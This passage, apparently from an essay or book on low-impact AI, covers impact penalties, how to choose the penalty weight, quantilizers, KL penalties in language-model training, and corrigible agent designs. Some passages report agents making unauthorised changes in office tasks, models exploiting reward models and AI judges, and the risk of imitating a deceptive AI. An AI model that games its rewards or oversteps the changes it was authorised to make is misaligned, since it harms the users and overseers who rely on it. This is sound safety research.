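The 2020 experiments show that a penalty can reduce damage nobody described to the agent, even on a board where much of the change happens independently of the agent. This is an advance on the gridworlds. The main comparison tested agents on the same eight levels they had trained on, but AUP still did less damage than PPO in a follow-up on the first building task, where every episode used a new level.

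The reviewers of *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), whose comments NeurIPS published, mostly admired the result but doubted how widely it would apply. One called it a proof of concept rather than a thorough evaluation. Another pointed out that realistic settings may have no clear null action and no room for a long period of random exploration. A hundred thousand random steps would be alarming in a hospital, even though they are harmless in a game. A third asked what the draft's figure of 46% of the side effects would mean outside SafeLife, which the paper does not really answer. Breaking half as many green patterns is clearly better in SafeLife, where they all matter equally, but an agent that caused half as many side effects in a factory could still cause the most serious one.

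An agent may also get a low side-effect score only because it is inept. Burden and colleagues trained agents without penalties for up to 30 million steps and found that the safest was a DQN agent stopped after 5 million. It had a side-effect score of 0.23 and passed 4% of its levels. The best PPO agent passed 71% with a side-effect score of 0.24. PPO agents caused the most side effects when they earned middling rewards, perhaps because they then knew only part of what to do.

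The trained agents also differ from the agent in the equation U = u − μR, which calculates the penalty for each plan before choosing one. In SafeLife, the penalty shaped the agent's habits during training, and the finished agent acted on those habits without calculating it. AUP therefore couldn't prevent damage while the agent was still learning, and in an unfamiliar situation it would protect only what the habits happened to cover. In a related note added later to his post, Turner calls it a misconception to treat reward functions as specifying an agent's goals.

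Nobody appears to have published a repeat or a direct extension of either experiment since 2025. Partnership on AI, the organisation behind the game, invited other researchers to compete when it published *Introducing the SafeLife Leaderboard* (2020), which is still the latest post on its *SafeLife* page. Overman and Bayati compared their descendant of AUP with the original, but in a gridworld rather than in SafeLife. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) also draws on the older gridworlds, rewriting some of them as text tasks for language-model agents. In one, the box that an agent could push permanently into a corner becomes a database whose structure the agent could irreversibly replace.

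Newer tests of side effects often avoid the problem of background change. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 language models 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task came with a list of the changes the user had authorised, and a program checked the agent's log against it. In 15.2% of the 2,211 runs, the agent made at least one change that was not on the list, such as cancelling a whole series of meetings when the user had asked to cancel one. Nothing in the simulated office changed unless the agent changed it, so the program did not need a second run without the agent for comparison. It recorded whether the agent had permission and whether outsiders would see the result, but not how much harm followed. In a real office, where colleagues edit the same calendar, a log would still show which meetings the agent had cancelled, but not which of the colleagues'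 later cancellations happened as a result. Finding that out would take something like SafeLife's comparison with a world where the agent never acted.

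## The pinkest object and how much impact to allow

Even with a perfect impact measure, the designer would have to choose the penalty weight μ. The obvious procedure is to start with μ so high that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent does something useful. Naiff and Goel consider this safe in principle, but Armstrong and Levinstein give two reasons to doubt it.

### Lowering the weight step by step

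One reason is that nobody knows how large the steps should be. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine a designer who takes a million steps through the range where the AI does nothing, then skips the useful range and lands in the dangerous one with the next step. Suppose the AI is useful and safe only when μ is between 0.012 and 0.018, and the designer lowers μ by 0.01 at a time. The AI does nothing at 0.02 and is dangerous at 0.01. Lindner and colleagues point out that with a fixed step size this jump might happen every time. Lowering μ by 10% at each step would work here, because the top of the useful range is 1.5 times the bottom, but the designer would need some idea of that ratio in advance.

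The range of useful penalty weights can be narrow. *TherapyGym* (2026), a project that trains therapy chatbots, subtracts a penalty for unsafe replies from the training reward and tried four weights. The rate of safety violations was 0.43 with a weight of 0 and 0.13 with a weight of 0.1. Weights of 0.2 and 1.0 often made training unstable, so only 0.1 worked. This was not an impact penalty, however, and the only consequence of testing a bad weight was a failed training run.

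Armstrong and Levinstein's other reason is that there may be no useful range. News that the AI has done something may spread and affect later AI research, economic policy or even philosophy. If the AI can foresee this, every useful action has a large impact.

There may also be no useful range of μ. Suppose a modest plan has a task utility of 0.5 and an impact of 10, while a catastrophic plan has a utility of 1 and an impact of 15. The modest plan beats doing nothing once μ is below 0.05. But the catastrophic plan beats doing nothing once μ is below 0.067, and it beats the modest plan throughout that range. However gradually μ is lowered, the agent goes directly from doing nothing to causing a catastrophe, even though the measure correctly gives the catastrophe the larger impact.

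### Frank and the pink objects

In *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?* (2020), Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, worked out when a useful range exists and how a designer can find it. In his example, a robot called Frank has to fetch the pinkest object it can find. An object's pinkness represents the task utility of a plan, and its distance from Frank represents the plan's impact. Some very pink objects are dangerous, just as a catastrophic plan can score well on a badly specified goal. A good impact measure would put the dangerous objects far away and leave reasonable ones nearby.

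Frank can take distance into account in two ways. With a *hard limit*, it fetches the pinkest object within a distance L. With a *trade-off*, it fetches the object with the highest u − μR. Amodei and colleagues had mentioned both possibilities in 2016, as a limited "budget" of impact and as a preference for small side effects. This table compares them, using invented numbers:

| Frank fetches | Pinkness (u) | Distance (R) | With a hard limit L of | With a penalty weight μ of |
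|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 0 | less than 1 | more than 0.4 |
| a pale pink marble | 0.4 | 1 | 1 to 3 | 0.15 to 0.4 |
| a pink marble | 0.7 | 3 | 3 to 30 | 0.011 to 0.15 |
| a bright pink bomb | 1.0 | 30 | 30 or more | less than 0.011 |

Unlike a trade-off, the hard limit never skips a good plan. In the earlier example, any limit of at least 10 but below 15 would select the modest plan, although no value of μ would. Turner proves that for every plan a trade-off can select, some hard limit also selects it, and that the reverse is not true.

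But a hard limit gives the agent no reason to reduce its impact once it is under the limit. Suppose two marbles have a pinkness of 0.700 and 0.701 and lie at distances of 3 and 29. With a limit of 29, Frank goes to the farther one. With a trade-off, it does so only if μ is below about 0.00004. Turner prefers the trade-off partly because it tends to leave a wider range of settings between the first useful action and a catastrophe. In the table, after Frank first fetches the pink marble, L can rise tenfold before it fetches the bomb, while μ can fall by a factor of 13.5.

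Donald Hobson, commenting on the post, argued for a hard limit on impact because a plan with a utility of 10¹⁰⁰⁰ and an impact of 10⁵⁰ would win almost any trade-off and would probably involve taking over the universe. Turner replied that task utility runs only from 0 to 1, which already keeps the agent's impact below 1/μ. Hobson's objection is decisive only if task utility has no cap.

### Mowing a lawn or delivering newspapers

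Turner uses an example about paid work to show when an agent switches from one plan to another. Someone can mow a lawn, which takes one hour and pays $20, or deliver newspapers, which takes four hours and pays $45. Dollars stand for task utility and hours for impact, so μ is what an hour of free time is worth to that person.

| Value of an hour (μ) | Net value of the lawn | Net value of the newspapers | Best choice |
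|---|---|---|---|
| $25.00 | −$5.00 | −$55.00 | neither |
| $11.25 | $8.75 | $0 | lawn |
| $10.00 | $10.00 | $5.00 | lawn |
| $8.33 | $11.67 | $11.67 | either |
| $5.00 | $15.00 | $25.00 | newspapers |

The newspaper route pays an average of $11.25 an hour, so it might seem the right choice for anyone who values an hour at less than that. But the lawn is available too. Compared with mowing it, delivering newspapers means working three more hours for $25 more, or $8.33 an hour. In general, an agent switches from plan 1 to a plan 2 with higher utility and higher impact when μ falls below

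**(u₂ − u₁) / (R₂ − R₁)**

The same rule delays Frank's choice of the bomb. If the bomb were the only object, Frank would fetch it once μ fell below 1/30, or 0.033. But the bomb is only 0.3 pinker than the pink marble and 27 units farther away, so μ has to fall below 0.3/27, or 0.011. A good safe plan therefore protects against a catastrophic one, because task utility can't exceed 1 and a catastrophic plan can improve very little on a safe plan that scores close to 1.

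### How much room there is before a catastrophe

Real designers can't list every plan and work out where each one wins. Turner's theorem needs only four numbers:

- R_cat, the smallest impact of any catastrophic plan
- R_ok, the largest impact of any reasonable plan, ignoring plans that another plan outscores without having more impact
- u_best and u_worst, the task utilities of the best and worst reasonable plans

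As long as μ is above 1/R_cat, no catastrophic plan can beat doing nothing, because its penalty is more than 1. Once μ is below (u_best − u_worst)/R_ok, the best reasonable plan beats every plan that scores too low to count as reasonable. Between these two values the agent does something useful without causing a catastrophe. Turner says there is a *buffer* of b if the upper value is at least 1 + b times the lower one:

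**(R_cat / R_ok) × (u_best − u_worst) ≥ 1 + b**

In his example, every catastrophe has at least 10 times the impact of any reasonable plan, and the best and worst reasonable plans differ by 0.3 in task utility. The left side is 10 × 0.3, or 3, so the buffer is 2. Frank's objects fit this example if the two marbles count as reasonable. The theorem guarantees that Frank fetches something reasonable by the time μ has fallen to 0.1 and doesn't fetch the bomb while μ is above 0.033. A designer who starts high and halves μ each time will try at least one value in that range.

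This version of the test is cautious because it compares the catastrophe with doing nothing. A refined version compares the catastrophe with a reasonable plan, as in the newspaper example. If the worst reasonable plan scores 0.4, the guaranteed range grows from a factor of 3 to 4.5. But if the reasonable plans differed by only 0.1, the simple test would give 10 × 0.1 = 1 and guarantee no buffer.

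The buffer is a ratio, so the designer can't use it alone to choose a starting weight. In an exercise, Turner describes a team that has proved it has a buffer and plans to start at a weight of 1, which isn't necessarily safe. If the measure used units so large that the pink marble had an impact of 0.01 and the bomb 0.1, Frank would fetch the bomb straight away. Turner suggests basing the starting weight on the impact of making one paperclip.

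The theorem's most important assumption is that the measure assigns catastrophes a large impact. If it gives some catastrophe a small impact, no choice of μ can correct the mistake. Armstrong and Levinstein's maximum over cells would have this problem in an election, because it can give a completely rigged result a score of one in a million. The one-step version of AUP had the same problem in the off-switch world, where it penalized disabling the switch no more than finishing the job.

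Turner acknowledges that designers will still have to estimate the ratio of impacts informally, but argues that they would at least be reasoning about the right thing. This is better than hoping that the penalty is severe enough, because it gives them a definite claim to check.

The theorem also assumes that some reasonable plan has a low impact, so it doesn't answer the worry that any useful act by an AI will have large effects. It also assumes that the agent foresees any catastrophe its plans would cause.

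### Adjusting the weight after each mistake

If designers can't estimate the four numbers, they could adjust μ as the agent works. Overman and Bayati do this with an agent that chooses the action with the highest u − μR, where R adds up how differently several overseers score the action and a cautious default. After each action the agent's controller receives a loss ℓ, from 0 for no harm to 1 for the worst, and changes the weight:

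**new μ = old μ + η(ℓ − α)**

Here α is the loss rate the designer will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustments. If α is 0.15 and η is 0.1, a loss of 1 raises μ by 0.085, and a step without loss lowers it by 0.015. The increases and decreases balance when 15% of steps have a loss of 1 and the rest have none.

Overman and Bayati prove a limit on the average loss over the first n decisions:

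**average loss ≤ α + ((μ_safe − μ₀)/η + 1)/n**

μ₀ is the starting weight, and μ_safe is a weight high enough that the agent always takes the default action. The average can stay above α only if μ keeps rising. But once μ passes μ_safe, the agent takes only the default, which causes no loss, and μ falls again. If μ_safe is 1, μ₀ is 0 and η is 0.1, the second term is 11/n. With a target of 15%, the theorem then guarantees an average loss of at most 26% after 100 decisions and 16.1% after 1,000. This holds for any sequence of situations, even one chosen by an adversary.

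The guarantee requires a harmless default and a controller that receives every loss. If half the losses go unreported at random, the controller can hold the reported rate at 15% while the true rate is near 30%. Overman and Bayati show that delays are less serious, because a fixed maximum delay only adds a term that shrinks as n grows. The rule as written can also push μ below zero after a run of harmless steps, which would reward the agent for having an impact. Stopping μ at zero prevents this and keeps the guarantee intact.

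They tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games with labels for 13 kinds of ethical violation, including lying, stealing and betrayal. Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the available actions for usefulness. Five overseers, all using the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, scored them for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The default was whichever action involved the fewest violations. These are the averages for ten 100-step runs of one game:

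| Setting | Violation rate | Highest μ reached | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the default | 0.0% | – | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 0.82 | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 0.57 | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 0.49 | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | – | 54.0 |

The zero in the first row follows from the definition of the loss, which counts only violations beyond those of the least bad action. With a target of 15%, the agent committed about 40% fewer violations than without a penalty and earned about the same reward, since the difference of 1.5 points is much smaller than the variation between runs. Overman and Bayati suggest that ethical play often coincides with high reward in these games, so this result may not carry over to tasks where the two conflict. With a target of 5%, the agent earned about a quarter less reward and still missed the target slightly, which they attribute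 to the short runs.

Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes because it controls a long-run loss rate, so they recommend monitoring individual actions as well. One catastrophe in 10,000 decisions adds only 0.01 percentage points to the loss rate, far too little to notice against a 15% target.

The update rule makes this worse because it lowers μ after every harmless step, relaxing the penalty until something goes wrong. In a game, an occasional lie is acceptable while the controller finds the right weight. But if the first loss is a catastrophe, the controller raises μ one step too late, which is the jump that worried Armstrong and Levinstein. Since ℓ can't exceed 1, a catastrophe raises μ no more than any other full loss. With a target of zero, μ would never fall, but the guarantee in the example above would still allow 11 losses.

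Overman and Bayati also show how the required weight depends on the overseers. If no action beats the default by more than B in task utility, and every harmful action gets a penalty R of at least κ, then any weight μ of at least B/κ prevents all losses. With B at 1 and κ at 30, B/κ is 1/30, the same weight that guarantees Frank won't fetch the bomb. So both methods need a measure that gives harmful actions a large R. Turner's designer has to estimate the size of that R before the agent acts, while the controller finds a workable weight by allowing some losses.

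### Ranking impact above the task

Another option is to rank low impact above the task instead of trading one against the other. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) designs an agent that is *corrigible*, meaning that it lets people correct it or shut it down. The agent has five objectives in a fixed order of priority: deferring to humans, keeping its off switch working, telling the truth, having a low impact and doing its task. An objective affects the choice between two actions only if they are equally good on every objective ranked above it, so the task matters only when the actions tie on the other four. The low-impact objective uses a version of AUP for agents that see only part of their surroundings.

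Nayebi produces this order by setting the weights far apart. Task utility lies between −B and B, so choosing a different action can improve it by at most 2B. If c is the smallest nonzero impact an action can have, any μ above 2B/c makes the penalty for even that impact larger than any possible gain in task utility. If B is 1 and c is 0.01, μ has to be above 200.

A strict ranking stops task reward from outweighing the penalty, but it also rules out tradeoffs that people would want. Under such a ranking, the omelette-making agent that Krakovna and colleagues describe would not break any eggs, and Frank would not fetch even the pale pink marble. Nayebi's proof assumes that an agent with a high-impact option always has a zero-impact one, but it doesn't show that the zero-impact option completes the task.

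*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025), a theoretical study of ranked objectives, argues that ranking is appropriate only when the objectives cannot be traded off against each other, which it notes may be uncommon. It suggests AI safety as a possible use, for example when the first objective is to keep an AI inside a sealed test environment. A strict ranking seems a poor fit for impact in general, since nearly every useful act has some impact.

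A hard limit is a milder form of ranking. The agent first keeps its impact below L, then does its task as well as it can. This allows the marbles and forbids the bomb, however pink the bomb is. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, developed learning methods for ranked objectives and used them to impose safety constraints of this kind. With a hard limit, the designer has to choose L instead of μ, and still depends on a measure that gives catastrophes a much higher impact than routine actions.

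Nayebi's weights are harder to apply when an agent acts many times in a row, because it might accept an impact now for the sake of later rewards. Raising μ doesn't fully solve this, since it also raises the later penalties that the agent might avoid by having an impact now. Over many steps, Nayebi can make the gaps large enough only if the discount factor is below both 1/2 and c/(2 + c). This limit is 1/3 when c is 1, and about 0.005 when c is 0.01. With a discount factor of 1/3, a reward three steps away counts for less than 4% of its value, compared with 91% at the 0.97 used in the AUP experiments in SafeLife. Above the limit, the designer has to clip the rewards, which Nayebi describes as common practice. Nayebi leaves the automatic choice of gaps to future work.

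Naiff and Goel consider turning even a correct impact penalty into a satisfactory constraint an open problem. They suggest forbidding only actions that combine a high impact with a low or very uncertain value. Their example of such an action is an AI restraining a person because its model predicts the person might commit a crime. The rule would allow a large impact when the benefit is large and clear, which neither a hard limit nor a strict ranking does. But the rule works only if the agent estimates value correctly. Frank's objective assigns the bomb the highest possible value, with no uncertainty, so the rule would let Frank fetch it.

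## Pink cars and whether usual means safe

Some proposals avoid the need to measure the size of an effect by asking how unusual the effect, or the action behind it, is.

Arbital's article on low impact imagines an AI that has to paint all cars pink. The owners will notice, and some will gasp. This affects millions of people, but whoever gave the order presumably wanted it. If the penalty counted noticing as a side effect, the agent would have a reason to interfere with people's eyesight. Exempting everything that follows from the cars being pink could allow too much. The paint might consist of tiny machines that keep copying themselves after the last car is painted, and the exemption could cover them too.

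Arbital tentatively suggests comparing different ways of doing the task. Most ways of painting cars pink end with the owners noticing, and only a few end with paint that keeps replicating. The comparison attributes effects that most methods share to the task, and large effects that few share to the agent's choice of method. It doesn't require information about which effects people welcome or dread. It also discourages offsetting, because tampering with the owners' eyesight would be an unusual consequence of a paint job.

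Whether a consequence is typical depends on how the AI counts the ways to paint cars pink. If it lists 990 methods that use ordinary paint and 10 that use replicating paint, only 1% of methods lead to replication. But replicating paint is made of tiny machines whose design can vary in countless details, and if the AI lists a million variants separately, replication becomes the typical result. Arbital leaves open which way of counting would be right. One natural choice is to weight each method by how likely people are to use it, which makes replicating paint rare however many designs exist.

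Even with sensible weights, typical effects may be bad. Arbital's example is an AI that has to shut down a nuclear plant. Suppose the usual methods release 5 units of radioactivity and an unusually careful one releases none. Penalizing every departure from 5 units would count against the clean shutdown. Penalizing only the excess above 5 units would permit the clean shutdown without encouraging it. The designer would also have to say which direction counts as excess. For something like hospital incomes after a cure for cancer, that depends on what people value.

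### Choosing among ordinary actions

It is easier to judge whether an agent's actions are usual than whether their effects are. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the *quantilizer*, a design by MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor that limits how far an agent can depart from ordinary behaviour without measuring the effects of its actions. The designer supplies a base distribution, such as the actions people might take, weighted by how likely people are to take them. The agent ranks these actions by expected task utility and picks at random from the top fraction q. When q is 1, the agent imitates people, and as q shrinks towards 0, it becomes a maximizer.

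The safety guarantee takes two steps to derive. Let D(a) be the probability of action a in the base distribution and P(a) its probability under the quantilizer. Actions below the cut-off have a P(a) of 0. Those above it keep their relative frequencies, but they now share all the probability instead of a fraction q of it, so each becomes 1/q times as likely. (An action on the boundary gets something in between.) For every action, therefore,

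**P(a) ≤ D(a)/q**

Now let c(a) be the harm that action a does, which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

**Σ P(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)c(a)**

The quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. If people would cause a certain disaster one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would cause it at most one time in 10,000. Nobody has to specify what counts as harm, so the bound also covers harms the designer never thought of.

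This table applies the method to the pink cars using invented numbers. In the last row, replicating paint does 10,000 points of harm that the task utility leaves out.

| Way of painting the cars | u | People | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 | Maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| by hand | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| in local garages | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| in a chain of paint shops | 0.9 | 0.099999 | 0.99999 | 0.9999 | 0 |
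| with replicating paint | 1.0 | 0.000001 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| *average u* | – | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| *average u minus harm* | – | 0.44 | 0.80 | −0.10 | −9,999 |

Lowering q from 1 to 0.1 doubles the average task utility. Lowering q further to 0.01 makes the disaster ten times as likely but adds almost no utility, because the paint shops already fill the top tenth.

The random choice matters. Suppose an agent penalized rarity, with R = ln(1/D(a)), and always took the action with the highest u − μR. R would be 13.8 for replicating paint and 2.3 for the paint shops. With μ below about 0.0087, the agent would use replicating paint every time. *when to use quantilization*, a post on the conditions for Taylor's guarantee, warns that agents with mixed objectives like this tend to settle on one fixed action, which may cause unlimited hidden harm.

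Taylor also proved that no other strategy achieves a higher expected utility with the same guarantee. All the harm might lie in a single action, so a strategy that is safe for every possible c can't make any action more than 1/q times as likely. Within that limit, a strategy maximizes expected utility by making the highest-scoring actions as likely as it can, as a quantilizer does.

### Where the guarantee stops

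Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examined cases where the task utility can overrate or underrate actions. A quantilizer's guarantee holds if actions can be much worse than their scores indicate but not much better. If ordinary behaviour also brings unlimited benefits that the score leaves out, a quantilizer may lose them, and only plain imitation still has a guarantee.

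Carey then tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading rewards. In one, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, and an agent trained to maximize this reward leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers trained on human demonstrations beat the maximizer on the true objective in all three tasks. A quantilizer with q at 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation in the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including the pinball game, the only task where the guarantee applied. Learning from a limited set of demonstrations adds errors that the theorem doesn't account for.

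The bound also covers only one decision. If an agent has one chance in 10,000 of causing the disaster each time, it has a 63% chance of causing it at least once over 10,000 independent decisions. People, at one in a million each time, would have a 1% chance over the same number. The risk can increase even more when harm depends on a combination of actions, because two separate choices with q at 0.01 can make a particular pair of actions 10,000 times as likely.

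Taylor illustrates this kind of harm with an AI that buys or sells one share every minute. Another computer records the trades as ones and zeros, and after a million of them it runs the record as a program. If the AI chose its trades to spell out the code of a dangerous AI, each trade would be only twice as likely as under a coin toss, but the whole sequence would go from practically impossible to certain. An ordinary quantilizer wouldn't do this on purpose, and Taylor suspects that quantilizing each decision separately is usually safe. But proving this would require an assumption about how harms combine, and adding up the harm of each trade would leave out the harm done by the program. Quantilizing whole sequences at once restores the 1/q limit, but the agent then has to plan everything in advance.

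The agent also needs a source for its base distribution. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests a language model trained on human writing, with a prompt asking how a good person would do the task. The agent could draw 100 answers and keep the best, which makes no answer more than 100 times as likely as in a single draw. But the model might imitate someone who only claims to be good, or a deceptive AI posing as a good person. This is more of a concern when the prompt asks for more capable people or the agent draws more answers. The post concludes that quantilizing adds little to the underlying model, because whatever makes the agent more powerful also weakens the guarantee.

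### The KL penalty in language models

A limit of the same kind is common in the training of language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model learns to predict which responses people prefer, and training pushes the language model towards responses with high predicted scores. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, explains that a model trained on this score alone may exploit the reward model's mistakes. Developers therefore subtract a penalty based on the KL divergence described earlier, and maximize

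**reward − μ × KL(new model ‖ reference model)**

According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the reference is usually a copy of the model from before this stage of training that already follows instructions. The penalty is added up over each word (strictly, each piece of a word). If the new model gives a word a probability of 0.5 and the reference gave it 0.05, that word adds the natural logarithm of 10, or about 2.3 *nats*, the unit of KL divergence when it is calculated with natural logarithms.

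The formula for the ideal result shows the resemblance to a quantilizer. *GARDO* (2025) uses this formula to explain how image generators come to exploit their rewards. It multiplies each response's reference probability by e^(reward/μ), then rescales the probabilities so that they total 1. If rewards run from 0 to 1, no response can become more than e^(1/μ) times as likely. A μ of 0.22 gives roughly the same hundredfold cap as a q of 0.01. A μ of 0.1 raises the cap to about 22,000, which could make a one-in-a-million disaster about 2% likely.

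Some developers limit the KL divergence, which constrains the average departure from the base distribution but not the largest one. A quantilizer with q at 0.01 has a KL divergence of 4.6 nats from its base distribution, and it can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million disaster to at most 0.01%. An agent constrained only by a KL limit of 4.6 nats could make the same disaster about 38% likely.

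Whether training would push a model that way depends on the reward. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if errors in the reward are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that enormous overestimates are not very rare, a model can earn unlimited reward with almost no KL divergence while being no more useful than the reference. If the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to real quality, relaxing the penalty makes the model more useful. The two reward models they tested seemed to be light-tailed. In one calculation, a model that used the best exploit they found in 1% of its responses would gain only about 0.02 in reward, and this would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats. A bounded reward also rules out the unlimited case, and Armstrong and Levinstein capped u for much the same reason.

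### An imitation is not the person

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) identifies a problem with the reference itself. Designers want the agent to behave like people they trust, but they only have a model that predicts those people. Suppose a person would never take a certain action, but the model gives it a probability of 0.001 because its predictions are uncertain. An agent that copies the model exactly has a KL divergence of 0 from the model but an infinite divergence from the person, because it sometimes takes an action the person never would.

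This matters most in new situations. A careful predictor that has never seen people in some situation can't rule out much about what they would do there, and it should be especially slow to rule out simple patterns of behaviour. A reward-seeking agent can switch to one of these patterns and take a single penalty for the switch. After that, the predictor expects the pattern to continue, so continuing it adds very little penalty. Cohen and colleagues prove a version of this for an idealized predictor that considers every computable hypothesis. Once something simple and unprecedented has happened, the agent can get nearly the maximum reward with a KL penalty that depends mainly on the length of the shortest description of the goal and the event. More training data helps extremely slowly, because simple things that have never happened before keep happening.

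They also ran an experiment with the language model Mixtral. The agent played a teacher and earned reward when the student's replies had a positive tone. Mixtral wrote the student's lines and also served as the reference, and the agent had a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation. With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty replies counted as neutral, which reliably earned the agent half the maximum reward. Most of the KL divergence came in the first few turns. With 10 nats, the agent did the same less consistently.

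A budget of 10 nats lets an agent always do something that the reference would do once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep silent after a student's remark such as "I didn't want to bother you." Another language model that compared transcripts chose plain Mixtral over the 20-nat agent 89% of the time. The experiment supports the claim that an agent can, within a small budget, steer an imitator into simple behaviour that people would not show. It doesn't test the more alarming claim that the strategies with the highest reward are simple, and the behaviour it produced, a teacher staying silent, is far from catastrophic.

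One proposed remedy is to replace the reference's best estimate of how likely a person is to take each action with a lower bound. The agent keeps several plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three models assign an action 0.2, 0.1 and 0, it gets 0. As long as one of the models is right, no action gets more probability than the person would give it, so an agent that stays close to this reference stays at least as close to the person. The probabilities now add up to less than 1, and the agent asks for help with the remaining probability. Nobody yet knows how to compute such a reference for a large model.

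*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a method that is easier to run. It draws a candidate answer from one of several models and tends to reject it if some of the others would rarely have produced it. After a fixed number of rejections, it declines to answer. Suppose two of three models would each do harm one time in a million. With at most ten attempts, the risk is no more than ten in a million, even if the third model is malicious. This bound has the same form as Taylor's, with the number of attempts in place of 1/q. But the models have to agree often enough for the method to produce an answer, and it doesn't help if they all make the same mistake.

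### When closeness protects

Two results show that a KL penalty may achieve little in practice. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that models learned to exploit the AI judge scoring them, to a similar degree at penalty weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, studied training in which an automatic check rewards some wrong answers along with the right ones. The KL penalty limits how much more often the new model gives these wrong answers than the reference model did. The rate stays low only if it was low in the reference model and the new model stays close to it. The penalty also depends only on the two models' probabilities, not on whether a change is for better or worse. Moya and colleagues prove that reliably reducing the wrong answers without losing right ones requires extra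 information about which answers are correct.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that a tight limit also holds the agent near the reference's level of performance, so it works well only if the reference is already good. *DAPO* (2025), a system for training models to reason at length, drops the penalty because such models are supposed to move far from where they started. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps the penalty but periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the model in training. The model can then keep improving, but what counts as usual changes with it. If an act could become a hundred times more likely under each reference, a one-in-a-million act could become nearly certain after three.

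*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives conditions under which staying close to the reference policy does protect against harm. If the reward is correlated with what people want across the situations that arise under the reference policy, then maximizing reward minus a suitable penalty guarantees a minimum improvement in the true objective. One of the two changes the theory requires to the usual penalty is replacing KL with the *chi-squared divergence*, which grows with the square of how many times likelier something becomes. The quantilizer with q at 0.01 scores 99 on this scale, while the agent that had the same KL divergence of 4.6 nats and a 38% chance of disaster scores about 144,000.

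The other change is to compare the situations the two policies reach as well as the actions they choose. On a cliff road, steering only slightly differently from normal can send a car over the edge. In tests that included simulated traffic, epidemic control and blood-sugar management, this kind of penalty gave better results on the true objective than comparing actions alone. It is also closer to an impact measure, because it accounts for where the agent's behaviour leads.

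### A rare act and a large one

Replicating paint is rare and has large effects, so both an impact penalty and a limit on unusual behaviour would count against it. Cohen and colleagues' silent teacher is rare, since hardly anyone teaches that way, but changes little in the world. A tight enough limit on unusual behaviour would prevent it, while an impact penalty for it would be very small.

Serving apricots for breakfast can have a large effect without being unusual. Suppose half of all people would serve the capricious voter apricots and half would serve biscuits, and the AI knows that his vote will decide the election. With the probabilities used earlier, Alice has a 0.7 chance of winning if he eats apricots and a 0.3 chance if he eats biscuits, so an AI that imitates people gives her a 0.5 chance. If apricots score slightly higher as a breakfast, a quantilizer with q at 0.5 serves them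 every time. This only doubles the frequency of a normal breakfast, as the quantilizer's guarantee allows, but it raises Alice's chance from 0.5 to 0.7. Taylor recognized that when ordinary acts have very good or very bad effects that balance out across people's choices, a quantilizer can upset that balance.

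## A kicked bucket, a deflected asteroid and the difference between size and harm

A common, physically trivial act can still do harm, depending on what people care about. Stuart Armstrong (2019), in *Reversible changes*, imagines a robot whose fastest route runs through a shallow pool. A bucket of water stands in front of the pool, and the robot would kick it in. The water in the bucket has a slightly different balance of salts from the pool.

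If the owner just wants a bucket of water, the robot can refill it from the pool. If a factory needs that exact balance of salts, restoring it takes a lot of work. If the water comes from the last bath that the owner's husband took before he died, nobody can ever put the same molecules back. Relative reachability gives a different penalty in each case. Suppose the bucket can be in two states, "as it was" and "changed", and the discount factor is 0.99. With invented numbers of steps, the penalties are:

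| What has to match | Steps to restore it | Penalty R |
|---|---|---|
| the amount of water | 3 | 0.015 |
| the balance of salts | 200 | 0.43 |
| the molecules | impossible | 0.5 |

The kick is the same in every row, but the penalty changes because the designer records different things about the water. What it makes sense to record depends on what the owner wants the water for.

The robot can't solve the problem by always walking round the bucket. Armstrong points out that almost every action is irreversible by some standard, so a robot could never move if it had to avoid every action that would be a great loss under some possible goal. Sometimes it should kick the bucket, for example if nobody wants the water and there is a fire at the other end of the pool. Armstrong concludes that only human preferences separate the cases where kicking is forbidden, allowed or required.

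### Trying to do without values

Alex Turner objected in the comments that AUP measures changes in what the agent could achieve and doesn't try to work out from the state of the world how much people are affected. Kicking the bucket would disturb most of the agent's attainable utilities, so an agent that looked reasonably far ahead would walk round it. Armstrong replied that this doesn't help when the robot ought to kick the bucket. The penalty would also vary with whether the randomly chosen auxiliary goals included any that depend on the salts or the molecules.

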